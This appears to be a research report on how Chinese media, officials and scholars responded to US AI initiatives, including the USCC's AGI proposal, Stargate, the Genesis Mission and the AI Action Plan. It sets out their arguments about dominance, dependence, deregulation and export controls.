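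Chinese attacks on that 2025 report were louder than anything that followed the AGI proposal, but they concerned other matters. Global Times published *USCC’s Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025) a day after the report's release, and a blog called Pan-African News reposted it. The article did not mention AGI. It objected to the commission's claims about Chinese overcapacity and its charge that China uses supply chains as weapons, replying that Washington does this itself through its chip restrictions. It quoted Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, who called the report "a highly politicized document based on pre-set conclusions". It also blamed "anti-China forces in Congress" for trying to undo the recent improvement in relations after a meeting between Trump and Xi.

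The official protest was again about Hong Kong. The commission had urged further sanctions on the city, and Beijing accused it of smearing Hong Kong's business environment and interfering in China's internal affairs, according to The Star's *Beijing slams US report ‘smearing’ Hong Kong business environment, achievements* (2025). Writing in China Daily's Hong Kong edition, Grenville Cross, a former director of public prosecutions in Hong Kong, also said nothing about AI. His article, *USCC’s Taiwan links discredit its ‘China report’* (2025), criticized the commissioners' ties to Taiwan and called the commission a waste of taxpayers' money.

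By 2026 the commission's analysis had moved partly away from the idea behind its proposal. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of its senior policy analysts, describes two theories of how a country comes to lead in AI. American companies bet on ever larger models and expect transformative abilities to follow. China, Luong writes, seeks leadership "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". Chinese companies release their models openly, factories and robots put them to use, and the data from that use improves the next models. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to its shortage of advanced chips. If this account is right, China could still gain an advantage in factories and robotics even if an American project reached AGI first.

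The commission's latest recommendations are closer to Luong's picture than to the Manhattan Project. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on how China exploits data and another on its efforts to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Kuiken had told Reuters in August, in remarks that Guancha translated, that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists other proposals from the final report, none of them for an AGI programme. They include independent security reviews of open Chinese models in sensitive uses and a new requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China show that their sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

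### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

The Manhattan Project comparison remained in use after the commission lost interest in it. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to link federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experiments. According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, it aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity in ten years. The order describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", a phrase that Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* also quoted. The mission is a presidential programme aimed at scientific discoveries, whereas the commission had asked Congress for a race to AGI. Chinese writers who commented on the comparison in 2025 were therefore responding to a different plan from the commission's.

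The fullest Chinese rejection of the comparison came from Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which belongs to the Ministry of State Security. In *America’s Genesis Mission*, an English article for the website China-US Focus, Li (2025) accepted that it made sense for Washington to pool its scientific resources but thought the wartime model did not fit, for three main reasons.

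Li's first reason is that the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort with one clear purpose, to beat Nazi Germany to a decisive weapon, whereas today technology, talent and money cross borders freely and no country can keep a technology to itself. The second is that building the bomb required solving particular problems in physics and engineering, after which the work was essentially done, while AI advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use across society. Li's last reason is that nobody knows which line of AI research will succeed. Chinese companies made progress with better algorithms despite the chip restrictions, which Li took as evidence that a central platform with the most computing power cannot control where discoveries happen.

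Li also doubted that Washington could carry out the plan. The Trump administration was cutting federal research budgets while it bet on AI, parts of the American power grid were short of electricity, and agencies, universities and technology companies would be reluctant to share their data and intellectual property.

Parts of this argument are persuasive, especially the point that AI has no single finished product like a bomb. The claim about free movement is weaker, since Li's article mentions China's restricted access to advanced chips. Li was also writing about AI as a tool for science and did not discuss AGI. The commissioners saw AGI as a single capability that would greatly favour whoever acquired it first. If they are right, AGI resembles the bomb in the way that matters most to them, and Li's second reason does not weaken their case.

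In December 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published an almost opposite objection. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang accepted state concentration but complained that the American state could no longer manage it. In the 1940s the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Under the Genesis order, the energy secretary has to secure access to data that private companies own, and the order six times makes its measures "subject to available appropriations". Zhang concluded that the United States had gone from owner to "mere tenant". That criticism would apply less easily to the commission's proposal, which asked Congress for dedicated money, though the commissioners also meant to rely on private companies.

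Other Chinese scholars accepted the comparison. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai called the Genesis Mission a national mobilisation comparable in scale and policy intensity to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. They saw it as a sign of American urgency. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University did connect the mission to AGI, in a chapter of the Tsinghua collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Lu saw the mission as part of what he called America's "model-centred path", in which a few large companies make their models as capable as they can and the state helps with planning, research funding and infrastructure. He thought this path was good at producing breakthroughs but hard to change if the chosen technology proved a dead end.

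The CCID analyst and Li disagree about the state's role in AI as well as about history. The analyst had recommended that other governments concentrate resources as the Manhattan Project did, and a year later Li argued that this method suits AI badly. Both work for institutes under Chinese ministries, so there was evidently no fixed official line on the comparison.

*China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (People's Daily, August 2026) takes from a New York Times commentary the idea that countries can treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons or like nuclear energy. People's Daily says that those who think of weapons stress AI's destructive potential and want strict control, while those who think of energy regard the risks as manageable and favour openness and sharing. It declares that AI should be "people-centered and used for the benefit of all", which puts China on the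 side of the nuclear energy view, and praises open Chinese models and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

The text does not mention the Manhattan Project, the commission or the Genesis Mission, and People's Daily distributed it abroad through a press release service. It is therefore better evidence of the image China wants to present than of a debate among Chinese specialists. People's Daily kept the nuclear analogy and objected only to its military half. Nuclear energy is an odd model for openness, since international inspectors monitor civilian reactors and fuel to keep them from being used in weapons programmes.

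A Chinese-language roundtable in Global Times in March 2026 used no nuclear imagery. In *以开源AI之“水”促世界共享智能红利*, Li, Zhang and Wang discussed a comparison from recent press coverage in which Americans treat AI as oil, to be owned and sold at a profit, and Chinese treat it as water, which should flow everywhere. Li Zheng, who works at the same institute as Li Yan, wrote that the American path keeps raising the technical ceiling while the Chinese path spreads the technology more widely, and that the world gains from having both.

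The most serious Chinese use of the weapons analogy is a warning about safety. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that humanity must keep AI development from becoming an "arms race", because the harm would be incalculable. Zeng accepted that one country might build the first superintelligence without international help, but said that making sure it was safe for everyone would require global cooperation. He said he would rather slow down a little than rush into disaster.

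## How was Stargate read in China?

Stargate attracted much more attention in China than the Manhattan Project proposal had. Chinese news outlets covered it within hours, mostly accurately, and soon reported American doubts about whether its backers could pay for it. Three months later, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a long study that describes Stargate as a government programme to build AGI, with multiyear contracts and the same priority as defence projects. No such programme existed, and the details closely match what the commission had asked Congress for in November 2024, which suggests that the researchers conflated the two plans.

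### The first reports

Central state media at first reported only the basic facts. On the morning of 22 January, Beijing time, Xinhua's *Trump announces $500b AI infrastructure investment in US* (2025) named the three companies and gave the planned sums. The only context it added was that an Emirati developer had promised $20 billion for American data centres earlier that month. A short item from CCTV's finance channel gave much the same information and added that construction had begun in Texas. Neither report included a Chinese reaction or mentioned Trump's remark at the event that China is a competitor.

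Business readers got more. Li Dan (2025), in *Trump Announces $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Investment from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle*, an article for the Chinese technology and business site TMTPost, quoted the remark about China and OpenAI's promise to help protect American national security. The article also lists the four companies that put up the first equity, so its readers could see that the money was private. (Some of the sums in it are a thousand times too small, because "billion" became "million".)

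Global Times' English-language news article *US’ $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025) went furthest in explaining American motives. It appeared on 23 January and relies mainly on two Chinese analysts. One of them, Tian Feng, used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company. He thought one ultimate purpose of the investment was to spread American AI around the world faster and "establish a monopolistic influence in global standard-setting". He also thought Washington knew that China was catching up and wanted to use the next three to five years to dominate the world market and widen its lead.

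Tian did not explain how data centres in Texas would give the United States control over standards. The most likely route is commercial. More computing power would make American models better and cheaper, more foreign companies would build on them, and everybody else would have to work with their technical formats. The White House made a similar connection six months later in the US AI Action Plan. Tian's reading fits that document better than it fits Stargate, which was a plan to build data centres for OpenAI.

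The other analyst, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, did not rule out that Trump would continue what he called an unreasonable crackdown on Chinese AI companies. But he thought Washington needed Chinese cooperation on AI governance, security and ethics, and so expected the relationship to combine containment with collaboration. At the end of the Global Times article, Chen Liming, who chairs the World Economic Forum's Greater China office, praised the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China had put forward in 2023.

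China Daily also raised the possibility of cooperation. In *Musk causes stir over AI project in US*, Heng and Shao (2025) quoted Liu Liang, an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, who called the two economies "highly complementary". Liu said that the United States leads in fundamental research and China in applications, and suggested that they work together on ethical frameworks and industry standards. Tian had said that Washington wanted to monopolise standards. Both men spoke to state newspapers in the same week, so the papers do not seem to have been following an agreed line on this point.

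None of these articles mentions AGI, although Stargate's backers had promised it at the launch. Chinese journalists wrote instead about data centres, money, market share and standards. They may have regarded the talk of AGI as salesmanship, or as less newsworthy than the $500 billion investment.

### A Chinese fund of 60 billion yuan

Alongside the American figures, Global Times reported that China had recently set up a national AI industry investment fund of 60.06 billion yuan ($8.21 billion), citing the National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. Global Times did not calculate the proportions, but the fund is about 8 per cent of the $100 billion that Stargate's backers initially promised and less than 2 per cent of the full $500 billion. The article did not call the fund a response to Stargate, and the fund can hardly have been one, because it already existed when the article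 appeared a day after Trump's announcement.

The two figures measure different things. An investment fund takes stakes in many companies and often brings in other investors, whereas Stargate's $500 billion was a four-year target for building infrastructure for one company. The fund was also only one part of Chinese spending on AI, which includes investment by the large internet companies.

Figures for private investment give a somewhat better idea of the gap. *ChatGPT's Meteoric Rise Sparks a U.S.-China AI Arms Race* (Sun, 2024), another TMTPost article, cites Stanford University researchers who put private AI investment in 2023 at $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. The US figure was almost nine times the Chinese one before Stargate was announced. State money narrows the difference, though these figures don't show by how much.

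Global Times described the Chinese fund as part of "a top-down effort" and Stargate as a project of three companies. Both descriptions are fair, but the Academy of Sciences researchers would write nearly the opposite in April.

### Did Stargate have the money?

Elon Musk, one of Trump's closest allies, soon gave Chinese reporters a reason to doubt the $500 billion. Just before midnight on the day of the announcement, he wrote on X that Stargate's backers "don't actually have the money", and a little later that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Heng and Shao made Musk's claims the subject of their China Daily article. They also cited Wall Street Journal figures for the main partners. SoftBank had about $30 billion in cash, and Oracle had about $11 billion but owed more than that. OpenAI had raised nearly $7 billion in October but was losing money. These sums total about $48 billion,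 less than half of the initial $100 billion.

A company's cash in hand is a poor test of whether it can build data centres, since it can also borrow or bring in other investors, as Stargate planned to. Musk was also not a neutral judge. Heng and Shao noted that he owned a rival AI company, xAI, had sued OpenAI and had traded insults with Altman for some time. They also reported Altman's reply that Musk was wrong and his invitation to visit the first site. Yan's (2025) Chinese-language article on the Global Times website, *马斯克公开质疑特朗普5000亿美元“星际之门”AI投资项目*, gave the same account and reported Altman's hint that Musk was worried about competition.

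The Chinese edition of Global Times gave the fullest list of doubts. Ni (2025), in *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*, recalled that in 2017 Trump and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced a $10 billion electronics plant in Wisconsin that would employ 13,000 people. By 2021 Foxconn had cut the plan to $672 million and fewer than 1,500 jobs. Ni also reported that SoftBank held 3.8 trillion yen (roughly $24 billion) in cash and equivalents at the end of September 2024, and that a Japanese fund manager expected investors to demand higher interest on its future bonds.

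Almost all of this came from American news organisations. Ni took the Foxconn story from CNN, the SoftBank figures from Bloomberg and the project's history from the Associated Press, which traced it to plans OpenAI and Microsoft were making under Biden. The only Chinese analyst in the article, Chen Xing of Caitong Securities, observed that in his first term Trump had built up technology at home before turning to sanctions abroad. Chen did not discuss the money. A reader could infer that new restrictions on China would follow Stargate, but neither Chen nor Ni drew that conclusion.

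Global Times told its English and Chinese readers rather different things in the same week. Its English article cited Chinese analysts on US aims, while its main Chinese report cited American journalists on why the US might not achieve them. Because the scepticism in the Chinese report came from American journalists, it is weak evidence of an independent Chinese judgement. An editor could have chosen these American stories to play down Stargate, but they were also the leading stories about it in the United States.

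In a Chinese opinion piece of 5 February, Zhu Shuai, whom Global Times identified only as someone who works in science and technology, called Stargate Washington's $500 billion "gamble". Zhu thought its ultimate purpose was to strengthen America's technical lead, dominate AI governance and standards, and weaken competitors' influence over international rules. Zhu also thought Washington would probably tighten export controls on chips and AI development software to keep the technology at home.

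Zhu nevertheless credited Stargate with meeting a real need. OpenAI had blamed product delays on a shortage of computing power, and twenty very large data centres would ease that shortage. But it was uncertain whether the project would ever get its $500 billion, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose new model came out in the same week as Trump's announcement, had shown that no single country or company could decide how AI developed.

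Chinese coverage was still sceptical in July. Just before the US released its AI Action Plan, Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of Global Times, reported that Stargate was struggling to make progress and had not yet taken shape. Its source was again the Wall Street Journal.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences study

*美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (roughly, "Challenges and lessons of the US 'Stargate Project' for China's AI development") is the longest Chinese analysis of Stargate found so far. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang published it in April 2025 in a Chinese journal on science and technology policy. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institutes of Science and Development, a think tank that advises the government.

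The Ministry of Science and Technology paid for the work, which gives it more weight than a newspaper commentary, but the ministry does not seem to have asked for a study of Stargate. It commissioned research on "major questions" in building a national system of science and technology planning, and the commission's number begins with 2024, which suggests that it predates Trump's announcement. The study is therefore better evidence of what government advisers were writing than of what the ministry thought. The funding may also explain why Li and Yang were so interested in how the United States plans.

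Li and Yang do not describe a method. They seem to have worked from documents alone, though it is impossible to tell which ones, and to have sorted what they found under headings such as policy, funding, data protection and talent. They list twelve references, all Chinese, on subjects such as cloud computing, automated financial advice and data security. None comes from OpenAI, the White House or the commission, and only one, an online article about the January chip rule, is about American AI policy in 2025. The description of Stargate takes up about four of the eleven pages and has no references. It also leaves out the $500 billion, Trump and the site in Texas, which almost every newspaper report had included.

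#### The threats

Li and Yang expected Stargate to harm China in several ways:

- **Chips.** They began with the January 2025 chip rule, which in their words almost completely cut China off from advanced AI chips. They then asserted that Stargate had tightened American controls further.
- **Standards.** The United States could write rules on data formats or software interfaces that Chinese products would struggle to meet, and use its influence in international bodies to make those rules universal.
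- **Alliances.** Washington was pressing Japan, the Netherlands and other allies to restrict exports to China. Other countries might then become more cautious about working with Chinese partners.
- **Markets.** American companies would compete harder in cloud computing, security systems and self-driving cars. They might also take business from Chinese companies inside China, especially in advanced manufacturing and financial technology.
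- **Data.** The United States could use AI in cyberattacks to steal Chinese research, and could use its privacy rules as a reason to restrict Chinese companies.

They also named competition for talent and shortages of computing power as threats, but did not go on to discuss either.

Much of this would have been true without Stargate. The Biden administration issued the chip rule eight days before Trump announced the project, and American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands began even earlier. Li and Yang named no export restriction that resulted from Stargate. Their argument about markets is sounder, because more computing power should help American companies offer better products. But they said little about the most direct effect of huge data centres, which is that American laboratories could train larger models than Chinese laboratories could.

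AGI is also missing from the list. Li and Yang described it as the core goal of Stargate and explained that it requires a machine to learn on its own, understand deeply, adapt and create, but they did not consider what would happen to China if the United States succeeded. The threats they listed all concern trade, access to technology or security in the ordinary sense. They also did not explain why anyone might think that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

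#### The advice

Li and Yang concluded from the American example that China should set clearer goals for AI and pool the resources of government, companies, universities and research institutes. They recommended more public money for basic research, and tax breaks and cheaper loans for AI companies. They cited Huawei's work on 5G with universities and suppliers as a model of cooperation.

For computing infrastructure, they pointed to China's existing "East Data, West Computing" programme, which spreads data centres and computing work more evenly across the country. They suggested research funding, housing and schooling for foreign experts and Chinese scientists returning from abroad. They also said China should take a larger part in writing international rules, join open-source projects and help its AI companies expand overseas, partly to break through what they called American encirclement.

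They described Stargate with a phrase that Chinese officials use to praise their own system, "concentrating strength to do big things", and used the plan to argue for more planning in China. The CCID analyst in Global Times had drawn much the same lesson from the Manhattan Project proposal four months earlier.

Li and Yang's advice is cautious given how large they thought the threat was, and most of it would have made as much sense without Stargate. They gave no budget or deadline. They noted that the United States had made AGI its goal but did not recommend that China do the same. They asked for "clearer" goals in AI and other key fields, and for a path of innovation led by practical uses in factories, hospitals, banks and farms.

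### A programme assembled from two plans

In their introduction, Li and Yang correctly say that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank will jointly fund the project and build data centres in the United States. But a page later, they describe Stargate as a government programme with its own laws, procurement rules and regulators.

Some of these features are unrelated to anything the companies or Trump announced but closely resemble some of the commission's recommendations. The table compares them.

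| Li and Yang on Stargate | The commission in November 2024 | Stargate as announced | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as the core goal | A programme to acquire AGI | AGI among the companies' stated aims | Either |
| Multiyear contract authority | Multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data-centre companies | No government contracts | Commission |
| Same priority for AI as for defence projects | A DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders | No defence priority | Commission |
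| Limits on foreign investors' board seats | A ban on board seats for China-based investors | A Japanese chairman and an Emirati investor | Commission |
| Strict checks on imported technology | Limits or bans on some Chinese-controlled products | No import rules | Possibly the commission |
| Hundreds of thousands of new jobs | No such promise in the AGI proposal | The same promise from OpenAI | Stargate |
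| An AI ethics framework and a body to audit spending | Neither in the AGI proposal | Neither | Unclear |

The claim that the shared features came from the commission is an inference from the wording. Li and Yang never mentioned the commission, and they may have taken its ideas from another writer without knowing the original source.

The most telling item is a limit on foreign board seats in key industries, which Li and Yang attributed to Stargate. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to stop investors based in China from getting board seats or special access to information at companies in strategic technologies. It argued that such seats give foreign investors "sensitive strategic information" and that a ban would protect intellectual property. Li and Yang also said that foreign investors could use a seat to obtain sensitive information, but the limit they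 described covers all foreigners, which makes no sense for a company whose chairman is Masayoshi Son of SoftBank.

The phrase "multiyear contract authority" is nearly as distinctive. It is a technical term in US government procurement, and a private company spending its own investors' money has no use for such authority. The commission had requested it in its AGI recommendation, alongside a DX rating. Two unusual measures from that recommendation and a third from the same chapter are unlikely to be a coincidence.

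One sentence in the study combines both plans. Li and Yang wrote that Stargate aims to give AI projects the same priority as defence projects, and that it will create hundreds of thousands of jobs and support American industry and national security. The first claim corresponds to the commission's DX rating. The second follows the OpenAI statement that Li Dan had quoted in January, which promised "hundreds of thousands of American jobs", the re-industrialisation of the country and protection for its national security.

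Another possible but weaker trace is Li and Yang's statement that the United States planned to simplify permits for data centres to overcome the energy bottleneck in training large models. Jacob Helberg had also linked energy to permits in Tong's Reuters story about the commission. But permits came up in coverage of Stargate too. Ni reported that OpenAI had complained in a letter to Biden's Commerce Department about slow approvals.

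The confusion of Stargate with the commission's proposal may have begun in the Chinese press. In December 2024, seven weeks before the Stargate announcement, Sun described the proposal as a plan to "consolidate efforts from government, private companies, and research institutions" and secure American dominance in AGI. Li and Yang's abstract describes Stargate in almost the same terms. Sun's article next discussed Sam Altman, who had himself once suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and OpenAI's plans for new infrastructure. A reader who remembered that article could easily have assumed that Stargate put the commission's proposal into practice.

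Li and Yang may also have presented other people's guesses as facts. They wrote that Stargate had chosen healthcare, smart manufacturing, smart cities and financial technology as its first priority areas. Zhu had named the same four in February, along with self-driving cars, but mostly as examples of where more computing power could be useful. Li and Yang also described Stargate's money as covering much the same range as the funds that the CCID analyst had expected Washington to create. Zhu and the CCID analyst may not be their sources, since such lists are common in Chinese writing on technology policy.

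The remaining features look more like a Chinese policy plan than an American one. According to Li and Yang, Stargate offers tax breaks and guidance funds for start-ups, protects data at every stage from collection to destruction, and sets up regulators to supervise AI. Trump's announcement included nothing like this. Global Times had reported that he revoked Biden's order on reducing the risks of AI the day before the announcement.

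Li and Yang may instead have known the difference and deliberately used "Stargate" as a name for American AI strategy as a whole. They did call Stargate an important part of that strategy. But they repeatedly wrote that "the project proposes" individual measures, and a reader could not tell that some of these were only requests to Congress.

### What the mixture does to American intent

Combining the two plans makes the United States look more committed to a state-led race for AGI than it was. In April 2025 the commission's programme had no legislation or funding behind it, while Stargate was funded but was a private business. Li and Yang describe a single project with the commission's ambition and Stargate's funding. They also give it a more hostile purpose, writing that it "explicitly" sets goals of competition and confrontation with China. Trump's remarks about China at Stargate's launch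 had been milder. The claim is more likely based on the commission's report, which proposed its programme as part of a strategic competition with China.

The change matters because it gives Chinese officials a stronger argument for matching the US effort. A recommendation to Congress may come to nothing, so a rival can wait and see. A funded national programme with defence priority suggests that the US has already decided to proceed and that its armed forces have an interest in the result. The commissioners had used similar reasoning about China to justify their own proposal. Advisers in each country could thus cite the other's supposed programme as grounds for starting one.

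Li and Yang did not take that step themselves. They described an American state programme for AGI, but recommended better planning, more computing power and wider use of AI, much of which was already Chinese policy. In their Chinese abstract, they accuse the United States of trying to consolidate its position as a technological "hegemon", a term that becomes "technology leader" in the English abstract. There is no sign that the ministry changed its plans because of the study. The study's mistakes could still have spread, since other Chinese researchers may cite an article from a respected institute without checking it against the American documents.

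In the Chinese analysts' defence, the line between company and government was not very clear in Washington either, as Trump's part in the launch had shown. Callanan noted in *Will Musk shoot down “Stargate?”*, an article for the American news site GZERO Media, that even without federal funding the companies needed the government's help with power and with permission to build on federal land. The analysts are also used to a system in which the state guides large private investments, and might expect the same elsewhere.

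That helps explain why Zhu still spoke of Washington's gamble despite naming the companies correctly. It does not explain the contracts, the defence priority or the limits on board seats. A correct account of who was investing in Stargate and who would run it was available in Chinese from the start, in Ni's January article.

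## How did Chinese media and scholars answer the US aim of AI dominance?

The US AI Action Plan was harder for Chinese journalists to misread than Stargate, because the White House had published the whole strategy. They objected mostly to its aim of global dominance. Between late July and the end of 2025, they and the experts they quoted made four main arguments: that dominance would divide the world into blocs, that exporting complete American AI systems would make other countries dependent, that deregulation would raise risks for everyone, and that export controls would hurt American companies too. The argument about dependence has the most evidence, and some Western analysts also made it. Chinese scholars writing for specialists shared many of these objections but spent more time asking who in Washington wanted the plan, and why.

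### How the press covered the plan

Global Times had published a detailed report in Chinese by 25 July. In *美发布“AI行动计划”应对中国竞争*, Ni and Wu (2025) listed the three pillars of the US AI Action Plan, counted more than 90 recommendations and quoted Guo Jiakun's mild answer of the day before. They complained that a strategy for developing American industry was full of intentions to confront, restrict and suppress China.

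As with Stargate, the Global Times reporters took much of their material from foreign media. They quoted a former State Department adviser who had told the South China Morning Post that Washington was closing gaps in enforcement rather than adding sweeping new restrictions. He thought the administration had done this without seriously endangering the interim trade deal reached in London. Readers could therefore learn that the new controls were narrower than the reporters' complaint implied.

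China Daily published two opinion pieces in the first week of August. The first, on 4 August, was *Use AI for global prosperity, not for dominance*, in which Zhang Xi (2025) wrote that "some nations want to weaponize this key technology for geopolitical dominance". Zhang criticised the American strategy of technological supremacy but did not mention the US AI Action Plan, and wrote mostly about Chinese policy and the recent AI conference in Shanghai.

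Two days later, China Daily was much blunter. Its *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025) named the American plan and called it "an irresponsible political diatribe against China", the harshest description of the plan found in Chinese state media.

No commentary on the US plan from People's Daily or CGTN in those weeks has been found. Xinhua published a column by Liang (2025), *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, on 15 August, but it was about China's own Global AI Governance Action Plan. Press commentary was therefore harsher than the Foreign Ministry's statements only in outlets where criticism commits the government to little.

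The objections had hardened somewhat by November, when two university scholars wrote for a Chinese website on diplomacy. In *China champions global AI cooperation while US pushes for dominance*, Li and Li (2025) argued that Washington wants to stay at the top of the world economy through "technological monopoly", and claimed that the United States is seeking AGI "with an almost religious fervor". The US AI Action Plan never mentions AGI, so they must have drawn the claim about AGI from the wider American debate.

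### Would dominance divide the world into blocs?

Zhang Xi took this objection partly from Zeng Jinghan, a professor at the City University of Hong Kong. The objection is that if Washington treats AI as a contest China must lose, the two countries will stop working on common rules, international standards will fragment, and governments will find it harder to deal with shared problems. China Daily added that American export packages for allies and stricter controls on adversaries could "split global markets" and "force countries to choose sides".

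Neither article names a standard that has already split or a country that has had to choose. Lu and Cai (2025), two researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai, give better evidence in their Chinese journal article *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*. They cite an American estimate that moving chip production back within national borders would raise chip costs by 35 to 65 per cent. They also report that nearly 40 per cent of American AI research in 2023 involved international collaboration, and that the share has been falling.

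These figures show that separation is expensive, but not that the US plan will cause it. The cost estimate dates from 2022 and the research figures were published in 2024, so both describe a division that began before the plan.

A defender of the plan could reply, in line with its introduction, that real dominance would produce a single set of standards. On this view, blocs appear only if China builds a rival system, which Washington hopes to prevent. This argument addresses the worry about fragmentation, but it will do little to reassure a government that wants a say in the standards.

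Some Americans share the worry but blame both countries. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University warned that their competition "may also divide the world into competing realms of AI products and governance". *Reading between the lines*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, likewise describes both powers as competing to set the rules. The Chinese newspaper articles, however, present China only as an alternative to the division.

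After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, People's Daily, a more authoritative newspaper than China Daily, raised the same objection, declaring that the world does not want an "AI Iron Curtain", according to Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. China Daily had used the fear of blocs to condemn an American plan, but People's Daily used it to invite the United States to cooperate on AI, which it called a "new frontier" for the two countries.

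### Would American exports make other countries dependent?

Li and Li objected that the American offer to export a whole "stack" of AI technology comes with conditions. They called the offer "coercive alignment" because partners also come under pressure to follow American export controls on semiconductors.

The plan's proposed tariffs on uncooperative allies support that charge. Ni and Wu had already reported the tariff threat in July, again citing the South China Morning Post.

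Cai and Wang (2026), two scholars at Fudan University, later argued in *From Technology to Power* that adopting the American stack would make a country dependent. The country gains technology, expertise and computing power, but chips and data centres are hard to replace once they are in use. It then has to keep buying compatible products and accept American technical standards, and it loses influence over its supply chains and the way it governs data.

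The American programme has moved in the direction Cai and Wang describe. Trump signed an order on full-stack exports the same day the White House released the plan, and in March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages. Cai and Wang do not yet have a case of a country that tried and failed to leave the American system, so their argument is about what the packages will probably do.

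Critics outside China reached much the same conclusion within a week of the plan's release. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), an article from the London think tank Chatham House, argued that the plan aims "to tie partners into dependent tech ecosystems" and compared the likely result to the long dominance of Microsoft Office. In the United States, a commentator at the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the plan treats even old allies as "mere markets to be captured".

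The main American defence, made in the same Council commentary, is that government help for full-stack exports would let American companies compete with heavily subsidised Chinese products. The plan likewise predicted that countries without American systems would turn to China, so many governments would in practice be choosing which supplier to depend on.

The plan also supports open models, which partly weakens the objection. A country that downloads such a model can modify it and run it on its own computers even if the American company later withdraws its services, though the country may still need American chips.

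Chinese exports could also create some dependence. Li and Li present affordable open models as help for developing countries, and a government gains some independence by keeping its own copy of Qwen or DeepSeek. But Lu and Cai describe Chinese data-centre projects in Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as important channels for expansion abroad. A foreign government would find a Chinese data centre about as hard to replace as an American one.

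### Does deregulation raise risks for everyone?

China Daily complained that the US plan would do nothing "to save humanity from runaway AI" and reversed the modest protections in Biden's "AI Bill of Rights". The article cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who at the Shanghai conference had compared advanced AI to a tiger cub that grows more dangerous as it matures. He warned that people might eventually be unable to switch such a system off.

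Hinton was speaking about advanced AI in general, including AI built in China, so his warning doesn't show that the American plan makes disaster more likely. The "Bill of Rights" is also weak evidence of a lost safeguard, because it was a set of principles that bound no company and dealt mainly with issues like privacy and discrimination.

Li and Li cited the plan's instruction to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. They contrasted this with Chinese rules that require companies to train AI on values such as harmony and solidarity. Their complaint is about which values should shape AI, and neither policy shows whether people could control a very capable system.

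Cai and Wang draw a clearer link to everyone's safety. They argue that political pressure to gain power through AI pushes companies into a technical race, and that companies in this race neglect safety work, which makes misuse or loss of control more likely. The most capable American models can affect people in any country, so lax rules in Washington would be a problem for other countries too.

American supporters of the plan regard heavy regulation as the greater danger. They argue that if early rules slow American companies, China may take the lead, and Americans will then have less influence over how the technology is used. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, titled its analysis *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The White House plan still addresses safety by calling for government tests of advanced models for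 national security risks and for research into how models work internally.

Lu and Cai accepted part of this defence. They noted that two new memorandums from the White House budget office kept some risk-management requirements for AI in federal agencies, and concluded that the administration's loud rhetoric against regulation could not translate directly into policy. The China Daily articles do not include this qualification.

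Later events supported their caution. By May 2026 the administration was considering government reviews of new models because Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to a New York Times report that Cai and Wang cite. The Chinese objection is stronger on international cooperation. Chatham House observed that the plan "stops short of calling for global collaboration on AI safety or security".

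### Do export controls hurt American companies too?

In Ni and Wu's July report, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's institute, said that American export controls break World Trade Organization rules, disrupt supply chains and damage the interests of companies in both countries. He gave no figures. He also noted that Trump wanted to expand AI exports to the rest of the world while keeping Biden's position on exports to China.

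Of the four objections, this one has the least to do with dominance as a goal. An American who wants dominance could accept that controls reduce sales and still support them. The objection matters more if controls also make dominance harder to achieve, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan later explained how that might happen. In Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, Cai said Nvidia and other American chip companies feared that Chinese buyers would turn to domestic chips if they could not buy American ones. The American companies would then lose income, market share and influence over standards.

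The Trump administration had accepted much of this reasoning before it published the plan. In July 2025 it decided to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip less powerful than Nvidia's best, to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the Chinese argument about dependence as a reason to sell. Just Security connected the decision with his wish to keep adversaries "addicted to the American technology stack".

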